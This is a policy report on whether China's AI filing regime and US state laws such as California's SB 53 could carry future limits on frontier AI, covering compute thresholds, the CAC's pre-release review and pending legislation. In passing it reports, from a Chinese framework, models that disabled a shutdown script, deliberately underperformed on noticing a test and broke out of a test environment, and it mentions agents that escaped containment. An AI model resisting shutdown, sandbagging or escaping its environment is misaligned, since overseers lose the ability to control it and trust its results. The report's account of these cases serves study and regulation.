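# Existing AI rules in China and the US states as a basis for future limits on frontier AI

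## What does it mean to say that today's AI rules could become tomorrow's limits?

China and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have binding rules for companies that build or offer advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these rules require companies to disclose information. A Chinese company that runs a recommendation feed, for example, has to file an entry in the algorithm registry, a government database, but can then carry on with its work. According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), the company states how it trained the algorithm and on which datasets, and submits its own assessment of the algorithm's security.

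By comparison, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is operating, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Congress has not passed the bill. During the pause, a company could not begin training a planned larger model, even if it had completed all its paperwork.

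Some analysts think that rules requiring filings take a government much of the way towards prohibitions. They argue that such rules give it latent capacity, meaning legal powers, procedures, staff and information that it already has and could use for a new purpose. Others think a filing system is of little use for anything except filing.

### What counts as a limit

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A frontier limit is a binding rule that stops or caps the training, internal use or release of such models. Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, including before any release. A duty to publish a safety plan is not a frontier limit. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but the developers write those plans themselves.

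The simplest frontier limit to state is a compute limit, which caps the amount of computation a developer may use to train or run a model. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The number that recurs in American law is 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a million billion operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that much computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sketches a full regime around such a limit, in which governments would ban training above it, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the limit meaningless, and verify that other states are doing the same.

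Nobody knows what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, but the developer can estimate in advance how much computation the training will take. Governments therefore use compute as a stand-in for capability and risk, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains. They measure it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10^26.

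California kept the higher figure. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the AGORA archive, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Companies that cross this threshold in California have more paperwork to do. A legislature could use the same threshold for a prohibition, which is a simple example of the latent-capacity idea.

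The 10^26 FLOP threshold already appears to miss some frontier models, though. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25. A few of its 2026 models may have exceeded 10^26, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Companies usually keep their figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 12 and 38 models would have passed 10^26 by the end of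 2026, with a median of 24.

Better algorithms will keep bringing models below any fixed computation threshold. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest.

A capability limit avoids this problem by restricting models based on what tests show they can do. The Sanders and Casar bill takes this approach. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe current models as able to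 automate research and hack into computers, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. A supporter might reply that the bill is meant to do that. Either way, someone has to decide when a model has the trait, which is harder than counting compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools a halt would need, and rates compute thresholds as technically ready but capability thresholds as needing significant further work.

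Another kind of limit lets a developer train a model but not offer it until it has passed a review. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a limit for the United States in 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises their bill as requiring federal review of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1,000,000 a day for noncompliance. China already reviews generative AI services before their public launch, though it does not single out the most advanced models.

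The newest proposal is a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human input. In November 2026 Casar called for a "skinny bill" on this alone. A day before Casar first posted the demand, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI use within research. But the bill Casar points to as a model never defines recursive self-improvement, as Reason notes. A limit on training compute would not stop it either, because a model that does AI research makes progress just by running. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a few chips can run it.

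### The case for latent capacity

Put as premises, the argument that existing rules are a base for frontier limits goes roughly like this:

1. A frontier limit needs working machinery: officials who understand the technology, a definition of who is covered, and channels through which companies report.
2. Such machinery takes years to build, and a government that decides it needs a limit may not have years.
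3. Registration and disclosure rules build some of the machinery now, at little cost to the companies.
4. The machinery is reusable, so officials can put new requirements into the old forms and channels.
5. Therefore a government that has these rules could impose a frontier limit sooner than a government without them.

Winter and Bullock (2026), both at the Institute for Law & AI, give the fullest defence of the second premise in their essay *Radical Optionality*. They argue that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal authorities all take time, so a government that starts only once the danger is plain will probably be too late. They think a moratorium would be bad policy, and want governments to avoid overregulating for now while spending almost without restraint on the ability to regulate later.

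Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the standard source on how AI rules can be reused. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, created a registry for recommendation algorithms, then required filings in it for synthetic media and again in its 2023 draft rules for generative AI. Sheehan called the registry "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each later regulation easier to construct. Officials also learned from the process. When CAC staff first met companies about their filings, they reportedly understood little of the technical detail, and the companies resorted to metaphors. Sheehan considers these meetings awkward and probably necessary. But Sheehan was writing about how one content regulation helps with the next, and added that the information companies now file "may or may not prove to be useful".

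The American counterpart is Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which argues that transparency and disclosure under SB 53 create the "information infrastructure" that later AI policy will need. The legislature had a similar aim. In AGORA's copy of the law, it finds that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge.

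The claim that today's AI rules could become tomorrow's limits has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which the metaphors of scaffolding and infrastructure describe, is that existing rules make limits easier to build. Legislators would still have to pass a limit, but they could borrow a definition, and the officials in charge would know whom to contact. The strong version is that a government could impose limits within weeks by extending the rules it has, for example by adding a requirement to a filing and refusing companies that don't meet it.

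Sheehan's own chronology fits poorly with the strong version. The CAC finished its synthetic-media regulation on November 25, 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. It had the registry, the staff and a regulation that technically covered most generative AI, but it still judged that it needed a new one. The draft came out in April 2023, more than four months after ChatGPT's release, and the final version came after July 10. Nobody was treating ChatGPT as an emergency, but reusing what the CAC already had still took months under good conditions, with a single agency working on a subject it already regulated.

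### The case that the tools would not transfer

The opposing argument also has premises:

1. A regulatory tool is more than a form or a database. It carries the purpose, scope, staff and legal basis that its makers gave it.
2. Chinese officials made theirs mainly to control online content, and the American states made theirs to produce disclosure.
3. A frontier limit needs a different purpose, scope, staff and legal basis.
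4. Replacing all of these is about as much work as starting afresh, and the old arrangement may get in the way.
5. Therefore the existing rules give a government little or no head start on a frontier limit.

There is good evidence that the existing rules were not written to limit what frontier models can do. The Chinese registry covers algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the power to mobilise people, a scope that suits censorship but is a poor fit for the risks of a model that is never released. Sheehan describes controlling online content as the reason the Cyberspace Administration of China exists, and doubted in 2023 that it would remain the lead regulator once regulation moved on to areas such as frontier research. California's legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency", and Brookings describes the result as governance by transparency "rather than direct constraint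 of model capabilities". State governments may also lack the staff to do more. Winter and Bullock, who support the state laws, think that states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports securely and make use of them.

The weak point is the claim that converting existing rules is as hard as starting over. Winter and Bullock do warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change, and more shaped by early choices, than people expect. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), the expert group behind California's approach, similarly wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that early design choices can create "enduring path dependencies". But if early choices last, useful ones such as a habit of reporting last too.

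A vetoed California bill also shows how a badly chosen detail can last. SB 1047, from 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock point out that if the bill had become law, correcting the figure would have required a new bill, while an agency with power over the definition could have changed it much faster. Under SB 53, a state department will recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them.

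Some opponents of limits worry instead that officials who have the means to take dramatic action will be more likely to take it, perhaps too early. Winter and Bullock call this the hammer objection. Anyone who makes it accepts that the tools built for today's rules would also work for future limits.

### Five requirements

To judge between the two arguments it helps to have a list of what a working limit needs.

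1. **A legal power to forbid.** Without it, an official who learns of a dangerous training run can only ask the company to stop.
2. **A rule aimed at the right object.** A rule about public services does not touch a model that a company trains and uses in-house.
3. **Information.** Officials cannot stop a run they have not heard of, and they need to hear of it before it ends.
4. **The ability to check that information.** A company near the line has a reason to report a lower number.
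5. **A means of stopping the activity.** A fine arrives after the model exists, and nobody yet has a way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a design for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, groups its mechanisms differently, under governance, enforcement and verification. However the requirements are grouped, a government needs all five to have a working limit, which makes the strong version of the claim very demanding. The weak version holds if existing rules supply even one.

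Filing and disclosure rules mostly supply information, which is also the easiest part to provide. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to mandatory reporting of capabilities or periodic inspections of data centers, so the obstacles to checking at that level are legal and financial. Monitoring built into the chips themselves did not yet have working prototypes. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, in remarks quoted by the institute from a panel about AI agents that had escaped their containment, asked for some of the missing parts, including the ability to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into internal deployments and "well-defined government response capabilities".

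Barnett's later paper argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it, by which Barnett means the monitoring of chips and training runs. This does not clearly support the strong version. The same passage concedes that such monitoring may not bear directly on regimes built around reports from company safety frameworks, which is the kind the American states have.

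### Restraint without a treaty

The ability to limit AI companies at home also matters internationally. Barnett argues that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. The United States and China have no treaty that provides it, but each government can see at least part of the other's domestic law. If both could limit their own companies at short notice, one might risk a temporary pause to see whether the other would follow, and either could resume if it did not. Without that ability, a government's offer to pause would be worth little because it could not carry it out. A government that did pause would still need to prove it to its rival, which it could not do with filings that only it can read.

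## How does a Chinese AI service get cleared for release?

A company that wants to offer its own chatbot to the Chinese public usually has to complete two procedures with the CAC. It enters the chatbot's algorithm in the algorithm registry, which requires fairly little paperwork. It also applies for the generative AI filing, a much longer review in which officials test the chatbot before its release. Both are called *bei'an* (record-filing) in Chinese, and companies sometimes launch after completing only the registry entry, believing they are done.

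Suppose a company in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, has trained a chatbot and wants to put it in the app stores.

### Two filings and a shortcut

The registry is the older of the two. It began with the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. The law-firm overview by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, lists five kinds of algorithm under these rules: those that generate content, push personalised items, rank, search and filter, or make dispatch decisions. Article 24 gives a provider ten working days *after* its service starts to submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. As Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, points out, that timing suits a record of something already running better than a permit. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.)

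In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" extended the registry to synthetic text, speech, music, images and virtual people, and to companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu therefore has two entries for its ERNIE model, one as the provider of a consumer app and website and one as technical support for business clients.

The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 requires providers of generative services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 rules. On paper, this is the same registry as before, but in practice the CAC set up a second, much tougher procedure alongside it. One of several Chinese lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in spring 2024 said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

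A company whose product only calls somebody else's model through an API (an interface by which one program uses another) just has to register with its provincial CAC office if the model has already passed the generative AI filing. This report calls that an API registration, to distinguish it from the algorithm registry.

| | Algorithm registry | Generative AI filing | API registration |
|---|---|---|---|
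| Covers | Recommendation and deep-synthesis algorithms | Public generative services with their own or a modified model | Public products that call a filed model unchanged |
| Timing | Within ten working days after launch, under the 2022 rules | Before launch | Before launch |
| Who reviews | The CAC, through an online system | Provincial office, then the central CAC | Mainly the provincial office |
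| Officials test the product | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security assessment report | Yes, a self-assessment | Yes, much fuller | No |

### Who has to file

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services for the public in mainland China. It leaves out companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A bank with a chatbot for its own staff does not have to file, and neither does a laboratory that trains a model without releasing it. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 entries in the CAC's lists, says the system also does not capture military research or overseas operations.

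The trigger phrase about public opinion can cover any service that gives the public information or interacts with it, according to 崔, 范 and colleagues in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a filing guide that Chinese practitioners compiled around the end of 2025. They say companies get into trouble when they assume, as the wording suggests, that it applies only to news sites and social networks. They also warn that a beta test counts as a public service if anyone can join, since the rules contain no exemption for testing. Some of Bit Wise's contacts had seen officials require the filing for products meant only for businesses.

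A developer that fine-tunes a filed model has to go through the full procedure again and file the result as a new service. According to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, changing the model's weights or running a separate copy of it can also require a new filing. A company building on a foreign open-weight model that nobody has filed in China can't rely on anyone else's clearance. 崔 and colleagues list building on such a model among the common ways of failing to file. The Guangzhou company trained its own model, so it needs the full filing.

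### From the first contact to a filing number

崔 and colleagues set out a preparation schedule of about five months: one for cleaning data, two for training the model and testing what it refuses, and two for fine-tuning and adding filters. The company also has to contact its provincial CAC office, and the procedure varies by office. The Guangdong office runs a preliminary test on site, which it wants two or three people from the product, compliance and algorithm teams to attend, and gives the filing documents only to companies that pass. In Beijing, a company calls the office, fills in an emailed questionnaire, waits its turn and then brings the model in for testing. In Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, a company starts by requesting the form.

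The application consists of that form and five attachments:

- a security assessment report,
- the service agreement for users,
- the rules that the company's data labellers follow,
- a list of keywords that the service blocks,
- a set of test questions.

Guangdong's office asks for at least 10,000 blocked keywords across 17 categories of risk, with at least 200 in each. The test questions must cover 31 risks, and the office suggests updating them monthly. Some are questions the model should answer, on subjects such as culture, history and law. The company reports how often the model refuses, so a developer can't pass by making the chatbot refuse everything.

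The company also hands over test accounts. Guangdong asks for twenty, ten with normal moderation and ten with no filter. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, also calls for both kinds. The unfiltered accounts let officials question the model without the keyword blocker, so they can find out how much of the good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filter.

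Provincial officials check the documents and run their own security tests. If they are not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and resubmits. Once the officials are satisfied, they pass the application to the central CAC, which brings in experts, consults the industry and police authorities and tests the model again. An approved service receives a filing number and a place on the CAC's published list. The company must display the number and the model's name in the product.

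In 2024, Bit Wise's sources disagreed on whether the provinces did any testing or just forwarded the paperwork. The later guides for Guangdong, Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu all describe provincial testing, so it is probably now standard, at least in the places where most developers are. It is less clear who does the hands-on work. Some of the lawyers had heard that the CAC gave it to outside agencies, but could not name any.

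### A filing that works like a licence

Scholars have disagreed over whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported lawyers' observation that many AI firms merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Sheehan argued that regulators treated registration as a licensing regime, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. The later guides support Sheehan. A company gets a number only after two rounds of government tests and cannot lawfully offer a public service without it, so the number is a licence in most respects that matter to a company.

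The CAC publishes the names of services that pass, but never of those that don't. One lawyer told Bit Wise that failing is not really possible, since a company can always adjust its model and apply again. Some companies may do this for a long time. Officials can keep a product off the market indefinitely without issuing a refusal, and so without having to give a legal ground for one.

### What the officials test for

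Services are assessed mainly against a technical standard. The current version, State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It has chapters on training data, the model and safety measures, an annex listing the main safety risks, and another on how to assess them.

The count of 31 risks comes from an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The Emerging Technology Observatory's English translation defines the "sampling qualified rate" as the percentage of samples that contain none of the 31 risks. If a reviewer draws 1,000 samples and finds at least one listed risk in 30 of them, the rate is 97%. Every risk counts equally, so a sample that reveals somebody's personal details lowers the rate as much as one with forbidden political content.

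CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the document, notes that some of the listed risks are familiar everywhere, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others are particular to China's censored internet, including how a model should answer questions about the country's political system and history. The CAC has not published how officials weigh these risks in their own tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected content security to come first.

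### What the state learns

Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the registry's user manual and its screenshots. A company had to submit the self-assessment, list its datasets and their sources, and say whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that the government got access to the algorithms or their code, which would have revealed more. Other reporting supported this finding, although some observers had assumed that the rules gave the government such access.

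For the generative AI filing the central document is the application form. 崔 and colleagues go through it part by part:

1. **Basic facts.** The company gives the model's name, a responsible person and a telephone number, ticks its functions from six types (dialogue, text, images, sound, video, code), and states its intended users and settings. Medical information, psychological counselling and critical infrastructure are among the settings listed.
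2. **Development.** The company states whether it built on a model that has already passed the filing, and gives the source and size of its training data and its labelled data.
3. **Service and safeguards.** This part covers the computing resources for inference (running the finished model), any outside cloud provider, and the measures for data security, privacy and content.
4. **Security assessment.** The company reports results for its data, its generated content, intellectual property, discrimination, reliability and refusals.

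The CAC therefore learns how much data went into a model. Anyone planning a compute limit would care more about the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the chips used for training, and the total training computation, but the guide's description mentions none of these. That is only weak evidence that the form leaves them out, because 崔 and colleagues condense the whole form into a few paragraphs. It is unclear whether Chinese companies report training compute to the CAC when they file. If they do, officials could check compliance with a compute limit using figures they already have; otherwise, the CAC would have to start collecting them.

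According to the Guangzhou guide, officials collect information on a service's functions, algorithm mechanism, training data and content moderation, along with test accounts and descriptions of the company and product, which suggests an interest in content. But applicants in Beijing also prepare a detailed account of the model's technical architecture, which would be hard to write without revealing roughly how big the model is.

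Some local governments collect such figures because they subsidise AI developers. 崔 and colleagues compiled dozens of subsidy schemes tied to the filing. Guangzhou's Nansha district pays up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000) for a filed model, depending on its parameter count and the number of media types it handles. Qingdao, in Shandong province, subsidises the computing bills of filed general-purpose models with at least 100 billion parameters. Beijing's Shijingshan district covers up to 30% of a developer's spending on computing power for a filed model, to a maximum of 10 million yuan. A company that claims this money presumably has to show its bills, but claiming is voluntary, and the records go to whichever local office runs the scheme.

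Officials also get their information late. The duty under Article 17 applies to offering a service, so it does not require a company to tell anyone when it begins a training run. Qian notes that a developer has to finish its model before submitting it for review.

### What the public can see

The public sees much less of this. When the CAC released the first thirty registry entries in August 2022, each was typically a single page of short answers. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, described an algorithm that adds up search, discussion and sharing popularity and multiplies the total by an interaction coefficient. Sheehan and Du remark that anyone could have guessed this.

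Entries for chatbots give little more detail. Alibaba's *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, the public notice for its Qwen chatbot, describes how the algorithm works in six steps. The user supplies an input, a safety filter checks it, the model generates a reply, a second filter checks the reply, the system tidies up the output, and the next round begins. This description would fit almost any chatbot in China. Only the company and the officials see the self-assessments, keyword lists and test questions.

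The lists are still useful as a census, but they count different things. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counted 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies as of April 2025, when only 346 services had passed the generative AI filing. The larger figure comes from a spreadsheet of registered algorithms that Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* introduced. A company must register each of its algorithms separately, so it can have many entries. The spreadsheet gives each tool's registration number, approval date, company, province and function, but not how capable the tool is.

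### How many services have passed, and how long it takes

The CAC had cleared 190 services by August 2024 (Bit Wise) and 302 by the end of that year, when another 105 products had an API registration (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*). By March 31, 2025, the total was 346, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). It more than doubled to 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and reached 988 by June 30, 2026 (Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026).

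By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the generative AI filing and 955 products had an API registration, according to the latest count in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). New filings averaged about 50 a month in 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. API registration, the shorter route, is growing faster. There was one registration for every three filings at the end of 2024, and there are now about three for every four.

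These totals partly reflect local government payments to companies that file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of other cities also offer rewards. Local governments cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation. Qian advises against treating the totals as a measure of technical progress, which seems right because some companies may file mainly for the money.

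In the period Qian studied, up to November 2025, the review of a newly developed model typically took two to five months, and an API registration took two to three. Officials have been trying to speed up the process. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering reserving the thorough review for high-risk models. Beijing's city officials chose to coach applicants one by one. In February 2026 they reported an average filing time of two months, with 216 models filed in the city, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

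### After launch

Companies have to update a filing after a major change to the service, and 崔 and colleagues count failing to do so as a form of false filing. The lists show few updates. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one of the more than a thousand filed services in operation. Changes reported in the news tend to concern where a service runs. In November 2026, for example, Apple's AI service completed a filing to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

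The lists mostly don't show new versions of a model. DeepSeek has a single entry, even though its V3 and R1 were very different systems and the release of R1 in January 2025 set off a rush of competitors. Companies could have recorded new versions in the algorithm registry, but Qian found that only a few developers ever did, in 2022 and 2023. The CAC may hear about upgrades informally. Bit Wise describes continuing contact between officials and providers after launch, much like the CAC's dealings with social media platforms.

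A company that never files can be penalized under Article 21 of the Interim Measures. Officials first apply the penalties in existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. If those statutes have no applicable penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticize the company and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 21 sets no fine of its own, but conduct that breaks public-order or criminal law can be punished under those laws.

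The cases from 2025 that 崔 and colleagues collected suggest that officials escalate enforcement one step at a time. Officials in Jiangsu found 50 websites and 42 apps offering generative AI without a filing or registration, and gave them a deadline to comply. A face-swapping app in Zhejiang that had skipped its security assessment disappeared from the app stores. In Shanghai, three websites that officials had ordered to switch off their AI features switched them back on, and the city's CAC office opened its first penalty cases under the Interim Measures.

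Larger sweeps have followed. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That total covers violations in general, not just failures to file. But only 1,586 products had a generative AI filing or an API registration at the end of June. Even if all of them were among the offenders, more than 12,000 other offenders had neither, though some may not have needed one.

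## How far has China extended its filing system, and could it carry a frontier limit?

The CAC has mostly built its AI rules from rules it already had. Even the algorithm registry had a predecessor in a November 2018 requirement that internet services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" assess their own security and report the results. Officials reused that phrase for the registry three years later, and then for the generative AI filing.

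### Four sets of rules and a plan for agents

| Rules on | Draft | In force | Interval | Carried over | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months | The 2018 trigger phrase | The registry; a user's right to switch off personalised feeds |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | January 2023 | Just under 12 months | The registry | Labels on synthetic media; duties for companies that supply the technology |
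| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | The registry and the 2018 security assessment | Duties about training data; in practice, official tests before launch |
| Human-like companions | December 2025 | July 2026 | 6½ months | In the draft, the registry and the security assessment | Duties about users' emotional state; a ban on virtual partners for minors |

Another set, in force since September 2025, mainly tightens the labelling of AI-generated content.

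The intervals aren't getting shorter. The CAC moved fastest in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and the companion rules took one and a half times as long. The intervals also exclude the time spent drafting. Rules take effect faster once the text is final. Companies had about five weeks to prepare in 2023 and about three months in 2026.

These times are short by the standards of Chinese legislation. The Data Security Law took fourteen months from its first reading to its entry into force, and the Cybersecurity Law took two years. The CAC is faster because it can issue rules jointly with other ministries without going through the legislature. But four months is still much longer than the few weeks assumed in the strong version of the latent-capacity claim.

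Drafts also tend to get softer in consultation. The April 2023 draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text requires effective measures to improve its quality. The exemption for organisations that don't offer generative AI to the Chinese public also became explicit during the consultation, and it now matters most for a frontier limit.

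China also narrowed its rules on AI companions between the draft and the final version. The CAC's draft of December 27, 2025 covered products that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with the public, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The final version, issued with four other agencies on April 10, 2026, covers only "continuous emotional interaction" and leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, compares the two texts. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact.

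By contrast, the rules for children forbid companies to offer minors a virtual partner or virtual family member, and users under 14 need a parent's consent. The ban is the part of the companion rules most relevant to frontier limits, because the CAC used its ordinary rule-making to forbid a kind of product outright, though only for one group of users.

China's 2026 document on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, is mainly a guide to pilots, testing and rollout for government bodies, state-owned firms and large platforms, and it does not add another layer of filing. Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026) lists its four priorities as technical foundations and standards, security safeguards, 19 application scenarios and an innovation ecosystem. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, whose comments appear in China Policy's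 *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, reads it as a supporting document for the State Council's August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy. An agent offered to the public presumably still needs the generative AI filing, since it runs on a generative model.

Standards for agents are further along. TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, published a 90-page report on agent safety in spring 2026. By Concordia AI's count, the report lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them planned for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but the drafters also propose limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In May, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's AI safety group, which discussed 16 proposed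 national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

### What officials have written about frontier risk

China's binding rules mostly cover what a service shows its users. Since September 2025, Chinese officials and experts close to them have written much more about what a model might do by itself, but mostly in non-binding documents.

On September 22, 2025, TC260 published guidelines on how generative AI providers should respond to emergencies (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*). The guidelines are advisory, as is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that TC260 has updated every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treated version 2.0 of the framework as a possible preview of later standards and regulations. Geopolitechs'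 *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI policy through these annual updates while it is in no hurry to write binding rules.

TC260 released version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2026) on September 14, 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the drafting and one of its technical centres took part, so the text is probably close to the regulator's thinking. The preface raises concerns similar to those in American safety papers. It says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape human prediction and control. It mentions models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test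 environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also calls for research into shared principles for handling catastrophic risks.

The document offers less support for a compute limit. In their list of risks, the drafters treat computing power as something to protect from flawed chips, hijacked training runs, stolen model weights and foreign export controls that cut off supply. Their opening principle makes innovation the first priority.

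The Cybersecurity Law is binding, and in October 2025 the legislature added a clause on AI to it, which took effect in January 2026. Under the clause, the state will support research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI concluded that the clause creates no new binding duties for developers. That seems a better reading than the one in Singh's *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*, which presented the proposal as a tightening of the rules. The same amendment may affect AI companies more through its higher fines, now up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst violations, because the penalties for generative AI services draw on that law.

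A binding rule from another ministry does apply to AI before release, and even before training. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies finalised a requirement that universities, research institutes and companies have an ethics committee review their AI projects before the work proceeds. Certain high-risk projects also need a further review by experts. Concordia AI notes that the draft required committees only "where conditions permit", and that the ministry dropped this qualification. The check is weak because the reviewers sit on the company's own committee or in a service centre that it hires, and the standards for what they should look for were still being planned that spring.

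The biggest change may be a national AI law, which China still lacks. Chambers describes how earlier plans for one gave way to piecemeal legislation, and as late as April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe". But on July 31 Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃, 2026) reports that on November 3 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, announced faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, on legislation for data, computing power and algorithms, and on safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI.

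A life cycle includes training, so the standards could in principle cover the stage that the filing system misses. For computing power, Wang used the verb *baozhang*, which means to safeguard or guarantee. Officials often use it for securing a supply, so this part of the law may be meant to ensure that companies have enough computing power rather than to restrict it. Wang gave no dates. The announcement is evidence that officials want a statute, but until there is a text, we can learn little from it about what they would forbid.

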